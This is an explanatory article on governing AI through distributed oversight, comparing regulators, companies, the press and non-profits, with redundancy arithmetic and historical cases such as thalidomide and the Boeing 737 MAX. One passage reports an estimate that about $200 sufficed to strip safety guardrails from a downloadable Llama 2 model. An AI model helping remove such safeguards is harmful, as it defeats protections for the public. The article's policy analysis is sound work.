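# Checks and balances across government, industry, the press and non-profits in the governance of AI

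## What does it mean to govern AI through checks and balances?

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) through checks and balances means dividing oversight among several groups that do not answer to one another, and giving each some power to discover, expose, block or punish what the others do. Each such power is a check, and the whole arrangement is called distributed oversight. The four groups are public bodies (legislatures, regulators and courts), the companies that build and sell AI, the press, and non-profit organisations, including the outside researchers who test AI systems. Supporters propose distributed oversight mainly for AI that companies release quickly, before any authority has had time to approve it.

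The idea rests on two claims, the first of which is that companies and governments cannot be trusted to govern AI on their own. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an essay by a founding member of the Oversight Board that reviews content decisions at Meta, argues that companies keep their own rules only while it suits them and that governments step in when politics rewards it. The essay's main corporate example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which in February 2026 removed most of a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards existed. Its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". On the government side, Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok in the name of fighting false information and cyberbullying.

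The other claim concerns ability. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that no single mechanism is sufficient. Other firms now build applications on large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Even the models' developers have a weak understanding of new capabilities, and many failures appear only in use. Even a perfectly honest regulator would have this problem. The two claims call for somewhat different remedies, because distrust is a reason to keep overseers apart, while ignorance is a reason to have them share what they know. These remedies can conflict, since groups that work closely together tend to become less independent.

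### Accountability and its parts

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives "accountability", which people often use as a loose word of praise, a definition narrow enough to test. It requires an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must be under some obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

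An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is weaker than accountability. A company that publishes test results for a new model, when nobody is in a position to question them, is being transparent, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability. A company that invites comments on a draft policy is only consulting. Accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if none are imposed.

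The sanction also need not come from the forum itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste but not stop it, so parliament then puts pressure on the minister. This matters for AI because a newspaper or a small research group can have an effect if a stronger body backs it. Bovens is doubtful about groups without such backing, because interest groups and citizens' panels often have no means of passing judgement or imposing sanctions.

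Bovens was writing about European public institutions, which must account for their actions because they hold public power. A private AI company has this duty only where a statute, a contract or public pressure creates it. Outsiders also struggle to work out who did what inside a large organisation, known as the problem of many hands. AI makes this problem worse because responsibility for one bad output may lie with the firm that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, or the user.

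The four groups differ in what they can find out, what they can force, and why they would bother.

| Group | What it can learn | What it can compel | What it gains by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Whatever the law lets them demand: reports, documents, sworn testimony | Fines, court orders, conditions on sale, in some cases criminal penalties | Votes, fulfilment of a legal mandate, institutional standing |
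| AI companies | Nearly everything about their own models; about rivals, only what testing and staff moves reveal | Their own releases, staff and customers' terms of use; almost nothing at a rival | Fewer lawsuits and scandals, customers' trust, an edge over competitors |
| The press | Leaks, court files, public records, reporters' own tests | Nothing directly; publicity can move those who do have power | Readers, reputation, professional pride |
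| Non-profits and outside researchers | Results of tests on public models, users' complaints, any access a company grants | Little, unless a law lets them sue or a contract binds the company | Progress on their cause, donors, members, academic credit |

Knowledge of AI models and the power to force changes lie with different groups. A company knows the most about its models and often has the most to lose by disclosing what it knows, while a public body with strong powers may learn of a problem only when someone reports it, which political scientists call fire-alarm oversight. A check on a company therefore usually takes two groups, one to find the fault and another to make the company fix it. Where the groups' work overlaps, one may catch a problem that another misses.

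### From rival branches of government to rival groups in society

The classic American statement of the idea, James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, concerned only government. Madison wrote it as a newspaper essay in February 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution. He argued that external provisions were inadequate to keep the branches of government in their places, so the government's internal structure had to do so. Each branch needed a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. Each also needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison added that one could trace the same policy, of letting rival interests make up for the lack of better motives, through human affairs "private as well as public".

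This gives a usable set of questions for any overseer of AI: who appoints it, who pays it, what it can do, and what it stands to gain. An independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or examines a developer's conduct) does badly on the second question if it depends on fees from the company it tests. The analogy is weakest on powers, because the Constitution gave each branch formal powers against the others, while a newspaper, for example, cannot veto the release of a model. Madison conceded that even the branches could not have equal powers of self-defence. Because the legislature predominates in a republic, his remedy was to divide it and strengthen the executive. The unequal powers in the table would need a similar remedy, and some public authority would have to supply much of it.

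The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied this idea to markets. Econlib's short biography, *John Kenneth Galbraith*, summarizes his 1952 argument that giant firms had replaced small ones in much of the American economy, so the textbook picture of perfect competition no longer applied, but large unions offset the power of large firms. In *American Capitalism*, Galbraith called building such countervailing power the best answer to economic power, and gave chain stores facing big food companies as another example. The restraint he described comes from the parties a firm bargains with, rather than from a constitution as in Madison's account. For AI companies, those parties include investors, insurers, employees and large business customers. Someone harmed by an AI system they never bought has no part in that bargaining, which is one reason the scheme needs non-profits.

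In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite asked what happens when the state regulates firms but grows too close to them. They adopted a model by John Scholz in which a factory and an agency each choose whether to cooperate. The outcomes in the model are tons of sulphur kept out of the air and costs to the firm.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
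|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single round, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. They therefore end up at 75 tons and $3 million, which is worse for both than 100 tons and $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain the better outcome through tit-for-tat, which means cooperating, retaliating against cheating, and forgiving when the cheating stops.

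The same closeness also leads to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a weight, α, that the agency puts on the firm's payoff, leaving 1 − α for the public's. Counting $1 million as equal to 25 tons makes the two sides' payoffs symmetrical. Letting a cheating firm off is then worth 50(1 − α) + 125α to the agency, or 50 + 75α, while retaliating is worth 75. Once α passes one third, the agency stops retaliating and the firm can cheat freely. But some capture does good in this model, because an agency that gives weight to the firm's costs has less reason to demand extra equipment from a firm that has already cut its pollution by other means.

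Their remedy, tripartism, adds a public-interest group to the relationship as a third player. Workplace safety is their clearest example. Elected union representatives accompany the inspector, sit in on the closing meeting, receive the report, and can bring an enforcement action if the inspector will not. Most Australian states had moved in this direction by the time of the book. In AI, the equivalent would be a non-profit that attends when a regulator and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) discuss safety test results, and that can sue if the regulator lets a violation pass.

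In their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds. They also warned that the scheme fails where the weaker party has no power base and no information. A critical reply, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving these groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection seems fair if a single group is chosen, but Ayres and Braithwaite partly answer it by making groups compete for the role.

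The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and city services that people manage without a single authority in charge. In what is called polycentric governance, many formally independent centres of decision, working at different scales, make rules and learn from one another's results. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, draws on Ostrom's related work on coproduction, in which citizens help to plan and run public services. It cites her finding that residents' involvement made water and sanitation projects in urban Brazil more effective and less corrupt. It also describes Porto Alegre, a city of 1.3 million where more than 14,000 people a year helped to decide over 10% of the city's budget, and proposes similar public participation in governing AI. Extending these examples to AI is a large step, because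 residents who can see for themselves whether a sewer works would have to rely on others to tell them what a model is doing in a data centre.

### Why supporters pair the idea with rapid release

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done, although actors who expect to be judged may change their behaviour beforehand. It therefore fits well with iterative deployment, which means releasing a technology early and in steps, then correcting it in response to what its use reveals. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and early funder of OpenAI, and the writer Greg Beato defend this approach in their book *Superagency*.

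On *Entanglements*, a podcast from the science magazine Undark, Beato argued that regulation should never be preemptive, because people often do not understand a technology's real risks until after some deployment. Cars, for example, got stoplights and guardrails only after drivers had discovered where the problems were. Beato counts commercial pressure, social norms and public trust as regulation alongside statutes, because they also restrain companies, and people can decline to use a product. In a Fortune interview, *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025), Hoffman argued similarly that AI is going to be built, that the market can broadly choose and that society can steer, but expects a painful transition.

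The podcast's host pointed out that people got hurt in those early cars. Beato replied that a standard of no risk would rule out all change. The journalist Adam Becker also objected, arguing that popularity doesn't give a product a democratic mandate and that markets deal badly with harm to people other than the buyer and seller. Becker cited social media as a precedent, saying it spread widely with little regulation and, in Becker's view, damaged democracy. Beato thought social media's record was mixed, and acknowledged that choice would protect people less if only three companies made models.

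The evidence supports about half of Beato's case. Early testing does miss problems. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests before release and then behave unpredictably in the world. But they conclude that somebody must monitor outcomes continuously, with mandated and funded systems alongside volunteers, and customers' choices alone do not provide that monitoring.

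Much then depends on whether the early harms are reversible. A developer can patch a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, reports an estimate from the non-profit Palisade Research that around $200 was enough to strip the safety guardrails from even the largest version of Meta's downloadable Llama 2 model. Speed also matters, because corrections that arrive after the next release may no longer apply (the pacing problem).

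### How it differs from self-regulation and from a licensing agency

Under self-regulation, a company writes its own rules, judges its own compliance and can change the rules when they constrain it, as Anthropic did. Meta's Oversight Board goes partway towards a stronger check. Its rulings on individual cases bind the company, and it has overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities. However, its wider recommendations are not binding, Meta chose many of its first members, and Meta is still its only funder. The Just Security essay, whose author helped found the Board, acknowledges these limits but still recommends it as a blueprint for AI. Judged by Madison's questions, the Board has effective means of checking Meta within a narrow range, but it depends on Meta for its pay.

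Under a single licensing agency, by contrast, a developer would need permission before release, and one body would hold both the information and the power to refuse. Its great advantage is that it could act before harm occurs, and it would clearly be to blame if something slipped through. The usual worry is that the companies it regulates would capture it. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites observers who feared that the leading companies would write the rules themselves, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed so readily on the need for regulation at a Senate hearing in 2023. In May 2025 Altman told senators that a system of prior government approval would be "disastrous", in testimony replayed by Undark. This change suggests that companies' views on licensing are not a reliable guide to its merits.

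Distributed oversight can include law, and even licences. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want supplier licensing, certification of models and incident reporting to play a larger part. Ayres and Braithwaite propose that firms write their own rules, and that the state ratify these rules and enforce them when the firms fail to. They expect gentle methods to work best when the regulator visibly holds severe ones in reserve. Distributed oversight does rule out giving one body, whether a company or an agency, the final word on everything.

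### What would count as success

Bovens judges accountability by whether it gives the public control, prevents abuses of power and makes organisations learn. Applied to AI, this suggests looking first at how soon after the first damage anyone outside the company knew. The second test is whether the company changes its conduct. Accountability would fail if a company paid a fine but carried on as before, or made a frank public apology but left the product unchanged. Finally, no group should be beyond restraint, including those that oversee companies. A regulator can punish its critics, a newspaper can print a false alarm, and a non-profit can serve its donors, so each needs someone able to hold it to account.

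These aims can conflict. Bovens describes the problem of many eyes, in which an organisation answers to several forums that apply different standards, and warns that overly rigorous control can produce rule-obsessed bureaucracies. A company with a single overseer may correct its mistakes faster than one with a dozen, but only as long as that overseer stays competent and honest.

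## Why might several overseers catch what one would miss?

An overseer working alone has to do all the watching itself, which takes a lot of time and effort. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, started from this problem when they compared two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let affected people and groups see what an agency is doing and complain when it strays, and it acts on their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms were more efficient because other people do most of the watching, though from outside this can look like neglect. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that an agency that expects someone to raise the alarm may not stray in the first place.

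A regulator could read only a small fraction of the conversations people have with a popular chatbot, but users, reporters and outside testers come across its failures all the time. However, people can report only the failures they are in a position to see. When a company uses a new model only inside its own operations (internal deployment), there are no outside users to complain, so either employees must speak up or someone must actively check for problems.

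Alarms can also mislead. Cameron and Gordon call the people who raise them sentinels, and review several ways sentinels' interests distort their reports. Students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but not when the mark is too high. A chatbot's users probably have the same bias, complaining when it refuses a harmless request but not when it grants a dangerous one. Sentinels with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that the body in charge stops listening. Cameron and Gordon's own model concerns elections, where a challenger has an incentive to expose an incumbent's failures. They find that voters can learn a great deal from such alarms, but only if they can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the alarms as fake. By that standard, a published test that anyone can rerun is a far better alarm about an AI model than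 an account of documents nobody else is allowed to see.

### The case for duplication

The fire-alarm argument explains why outsiders should help with oversight, but not why two groups should watch the same thing, which looks like waste. The classic defence of overlap is Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau had been on an airliner whose rudder failed soon after take-off. The plane landed safely because the pilot could use other parts of the aircraft to compensate, and Landau argued that government agencies could be reliable for the same reason.

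Landau argued that redundancy helps people notice mistakes as well as providing backup. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints, Landau wrote that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect its errors. Because any plan is an experiment and needs a control, Landau wanted agencies to pursue competing strategies at the same time but separately. The blog post applies this to the F-35 fighter, where the Pentagon committed itself early to one programme and had no alternative to compare it with. Similarly, a regulator has little way to tell whether a test that finds an AI model safe is a good one if only one evaluator has tested the model. If a second evaluator works separately and disagrees, the regulator at least knows that something needs explaining.

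Overlap is common in American government. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, cites federal auditors who counted 82 programmes to improve teacher quality and more than a dozen agencies with some responsibility for food safety. Most academic writers regard this overlap as waste. A minority defend it with Landau's reasoning: food stamps and the earned income tax credit both relieve poverty, so if one fails the other should still work. Doran argues that the overlap arises by accident, because congressional committees guard their jurisdictions and each creates and protects its own programmes. The existence of overlap is therefore poor evidence that it works. Critics also said that fragmented and overlapping regulation contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

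### The arithmetic of overlapping checks

Suppose several overseers look for the same fault and any one of them is enough to find it. Suppose also that their chances of missing it are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. The chance that all of them miss it is then the product of their separate chances:

P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Engineers use independent backups for the same reason. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of a part with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If a second, identical part backs it up and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

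No overseer of AI is nearly that reliable, but combining mediocre checks also quickly reduces the share of faults missed. For example, four overseers that each catch half of all faults would together miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases the company keeps the evidence so secret that none of the four can see it. They miss all of those cases, plus 6.25% of the remaining 70%, for a total of about 34%. The secrecy is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. The table varies the assumptions, and its figures are also illustrative.

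| Overseers, each catching half of the faults it could see | Share of cases hidden from all | Share of faults that all miss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 65% |
| Four | none | 6.25% |
| Four | 30% | 34.4% |
| Eight | 30% | 30.3% |
| Four | 10% | 15.6% |

Four overseers still catch much more than one when a company is secretive. Going from four to eight then helps very little, because no number of overseers can push the share of problems missed below the 30% that are hidden. Cutting the hidden share to 10% more than halves the misses. Once a few overseers exist, giving them more access helps more than adding others.

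The assumption most likely to be false is that overseers fail independently. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly fairly safely on one. Downer recounts that the industry thought a failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as a faulty instrument. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted once the aircraft had sunk below the cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, because the software on both produced a number too large to handle. Similarly, if four overseers all depend on the developer's own safety report, an error in the report reaches all of them.

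Engineers reduce the risk of backups failing together by making them different from one another. They may give the same job to separate design teams, though Downer warns that people with similar training tend to produce similar designs. Or they may give the backups different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Experiments suggest that varied backups are safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if they were fully independent. This is the best argument for spreading oversight across different kinds of group rather than setting up four regulators. The groups get their information in different ways, so the same act of concealment is less likely to fool them all.

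### Finding a fault is only the first step

When several overseers check for the same fault, only one of them needs to find it. But correcting the fault takes four more steps, and all of them must succeed. Someone has to expose the fault, someone has to judge whether it matters, someone has to compel the company to act, and the company has to correct it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has, about 41% of the faults found will be corrected (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

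The two calculations combine badly. In the secretive case above, the four overseers find about 66% of faults, and 41% of those reach correction, so the company ends up fixing about 27%. Even perfect detection would raise this only to 41%. Overlap helps here too, if a second body can step in wherever the first one fails. Two independent chances at each step, each with an 80% success rate, give 96% per step and about 85% for the chain. In practice the later steps have the fewest backups, since many groups can expose a fault in an AI model but few besides public bodies can force a company to fix it. (These sums also ignore delay, and a correction that arrives two years late counts as a success.)

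Researchers know more about the alarms that alert overseers to problems than about what happens afterward. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists had explained the procedures by which Congress controls agencies, but knew far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene. The procedures sometimes depend on those interventions to work. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described a field divided between scholars who assumed that expert agencies would systematically mislead legislators and those who assumed that oversight was enough to deal with the problem. Assigning an 80% success rate to any link in AI oversight would be a similar guess.

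### How more safeguards can make things less safe

The product rule also assumes that adding a second overseer leaves the first as effective as before. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work on overlapping agencies for treating their behaviour as fixed, when agencies can choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the politicians they answer to.

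The best-known warning comes from nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger, and gave three ways this might happen.

Extra safeguards can do net harm, and one reason is common-cause failure. Each additional guard might be working for terrorists, and one traitor can undo the whole force. In Downer's example of aircraft engines, each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on any one working engine. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines add more risk of explosion than they remove risk of losing all power. In AI oversight, the similar danger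 is a leak. Each outside body with access to an unreleased model, or to details of an unfixed security flaw, is another place from which someone could steal the model or the details.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, answered that numbers also protect against traitors. A large force can require that nobody perform a critical task alone. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but the same betrayal would barely weaken a force of twenty. This applies only partly to AI, because a second evaluator can expose a dishonest first one but can't retrieve a stolen model. It therefore makes sense to give each overseer only the access its job requires.

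Sagan's next mechanism is shirking, where each guard relies on the others to stay alert. Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, yet it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. The same worry applies to AI, where a regulator may skip a test because an independent evaluator has run one, while the evaluator assumes that the regulator will look more closely.

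The damage from shirking depends heavily on how it grows as guards are added. Bunn describes Sagan's model as one in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. By the product rule, protection then peaks at about 84% with two guards, drops to 56% with five and disappears with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then climbs to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the multiplier is 0.95, protection approaches 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn thought the multiplying versions more realistic, since experienced people around the world do protect sites with large forces. Having more colleagues may even make guards braver. Some at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they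 were so badly outgunned.

In a simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), shirking by guards likewise wasted effort but did not, on its own, reduce security below its starting point. With the numbers in an earlier version of the paper, it takes 17 or 18 guards to do the work of ten. Infiltration made the system backfire, and shirking made that worse. The result depends on an assumption that guards never lose more than 45% of their effectiveness, however many colleagues they have. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for overseers of AI.

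Sagan's last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. NASA knew that the O-rings sealing the Space Shuttle's booster rockets were troublesome, but each had a backup, and Downer suggests that this false comfort contributed to the decision to launch *Challenger* in 1986. An AI company could release a model sooner because it expects outsiders to find whatever it has missed. Iterative deployment makes this a policy, which is reasonable if outsiders find the problems while they can still be fixed. But a company would be reckless to count on checks that it has never seen work.

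Some extra risk may be worth accepting, since people add brakes to cars partly so that they can drive faster. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone did not make security collapse, because managers opened more risky sites when they felt safe and cut back when they didn't. But this used up the safety margin, so a later infiltration could cause a collapse. Expanding the capacity to supervise guards as fast as the number of guards stopped the added security from backfiring in the model. For AI, this would mean expanding the capacity to check evaluators as their number grows.

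Bunn argued more broadly that Sagan had warned that adding guards could do harm, but had not shown that it does. Nobody knew how security changed as guards were added, and Bunn wanted to find out through mock break-ins designed by people outside the guard force. A similar test could work for AI oversight. Researchers would plant known faults in a test model and count how many each overseer finds, alone and alongside others.

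### When nobody has to answer for a failure

Overlap among overseers can make it harder to assign responsibility after something goes wrong, which is known as the problem of many hands. For *Many hands make many fingers to point* (2023), Slota, Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy. The interviewees said that spreading responsibility across design, deployment and regulation hinders accountability and leaves users who don't understand a system unable to challenge its effects on them.

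Adding overseers makes it easier for each one to avoid blame. If a dangerous model gets past a regulator, an evaluator and the developer's own safety team, each can point out that the other two also passed it, an excuse that a single licensing agency would not have.

*The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011) traces the disagreement to a dispute in the early 1940s between the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer. Finer wanted a clear hierarchy in which officials answer to elected politicians, who can punish them. Friedrich thought government had become too large and complex for this to be enough, so he wanted professional norms and a sense of personal responsibility, along with additional accountability mechanisms.

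Defenders of distributed oversight can propose that any number of groups look for faults, since adding one rarely stops the others from looking. One named body can then have the duty to decide what happens next, and to give its reasons in public if it does nothing. This would prevent most of the problem of groups blaming one another, but the named body could become a single point of failure. Downer notes that the mechanism that decides when to switch to a backup often has this weakness, and that backing it up would require another mechanism to choose between the two. A named decision-maker for AI would be especially vulnerable if AI companies captured it. Courts or legislators could overrule it, but they would be slower and would need someone to tell them that it had failed.

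## How did such checks work on earlier technologies?

Those calculations used invented success rates. Earlier technologies provide real, dated cases in which someone found a fault, someone publicised it, and a public body either acted or didn't.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician who had joined a month earlier, because her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. Kelsey said in an FDA oral history that the agency had 60 days to object before approval became automatic. She kept objecting because many of the doctors' reports in the application were closer to testimonials than to studies, and a chemist who read German found mistakes in the company's translations. Early in 1961 she read a letter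 in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in long-term users. She then asked what months of exposure might do to a fetus, and Merrell had no adequate study of this.

Kelsey was able to hold thalidomide back without knowing that it caused birth defects, because the law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe. She was surprised when Merrell told her, on 30 November 1961, that the German manufacturer was withdrawing it because of the defects. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, compared with an estimated 17 in the United States. In about half of the American cases, the mother had obtained the drug overseas.

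The other half happened because Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for clinical trials. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, the company's first warning, in December 1961, went only to the 37 doctors named in its application, who were the only ones the FDA knew about. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had spent six weeks investigating in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. Five days later the FDA asked Merrell for a full list of the doctors. On 20 July, nearly eight months after Merrell's call to Kelsey, the agency's commissioner heard that the recall was complete.

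Another possible check failed because of false information. Kelsey recalled that H. Weicker, who knew about the German cases, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more such births. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, had. But the German manufacturer had given the impression that thalidomide was on sale in the United States, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to show that the drug was not the cause.

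The first press reports had little effect. *Time* ran an article headed "Sleeping Pill Nightmare" in February 1962, and *The New York Times* reported Taussig's findings on page 37 in April, but most Americans had not heard of thalidomide. That changed on 15 July, when *The Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page. A historian interviewed by Scientific American said the story was leaked by the camp of Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been trying for years to pass a drug bill. President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October (*Keeping watch*, University of Chicago Magazine), 87 days after the *Post* article appeared.

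FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law and the regulations that followed also closed the gap Merrell had used, by requiring companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, name the doctors involved and obtain patients' consent.

### Car safety

When the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965, the US government had no general power to set safety standards for new cars. Much of his evidence was years old. Researchers had studied how steering columns and dashboards injure people in crashes since the early 1950s, and more than 100 lawsuits blamed the Chevrolet Corvair's handling for accidents. Nader used this evidence to argue that manufacturers were blaming drivers for injuries that better design could prevent.

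A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on car safety in 1965, and Nader testified in February 1966. General Motors, which made the Corvair, hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. Reporters exposed this in March, the company's president apologised before the subcommittee, and Nader's book became a best-seller. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September, just over nine months after the book's publication. The law let the government set standards for new cars and made manufacturers tell owners about defects.

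Luck played a large part in this, since the law might have been much weaker if the company had ignored Nader. His best-known charge, that the early Corvair was unusually likely to go out of control, did not hold up well. A government study concluded in 1972 that it was no more likely to do so than comparable cars. His broader claim, that cars could protect their occupants far better, has held up. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by roughly three-quarters, though they were already falling before 1966, and roads and emergency medicine improved too.

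Beato is right that car regulation grew out of experience on the road, but more than a million people in the United States died in traffic before the law passed. The millionth death came in 1951, 15 years earlier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had full power to refuse to certify an aircraft or to ground it, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

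The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of pilots' manuals. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and the FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

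The FAA had over four months to act between the two crashes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. *The Seattle Times* was preparing a story on flaws in the original safety analysis and put the details to Boeing and the FAA days before the second crash, but published it only afterwards. China's regulator grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash, and Europe's followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. Having several national regulators helped, but only after the second crash.

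The House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months, received about 600,000 pages of records and heard from numerous whistleblowers. It blamed regulatory capture, among other things. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main factors, which include production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", in which Boeing staff represented the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, so readers may want to discount some of its harsher judgements. But Boeing and the FAA both said the certification complied with the rules. If so, the rules allowed the certification of a model that crashed twice in five months. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020.

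The FAA relied on Boeing's own analysis, so the two were far from independent checks on the aircraft.

### Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that reporters had misread small surveys. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because Facebook held the data. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook had suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

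Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first stories. Governments acted much more slowly. More than 40 states sued the company, by then called Meta, in October 2023. The US Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, but it had proposed the law nine months before the *Journal*'s stories, so Haugen deserves at most part of the credit.

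### Who reveals corporate fraud?

Four cases are too few to tell how often each kind of overseer is the first to expose a problem. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied a much larger set. They started with 2,171 class actions by investors in US federal courts between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed dismissed suits, suits that settled for under $3 million and others that looked weak, which left 216. These are alleged frauds, because the companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

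For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles to work out who first exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the public remembers. At the energy company Enron, for example, they credit a story in the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than the executive Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the whistleblower. Companies' own managers or boards revealed 64 of the frauds. The table covers the other 152, and its last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines.

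| Who first revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
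| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

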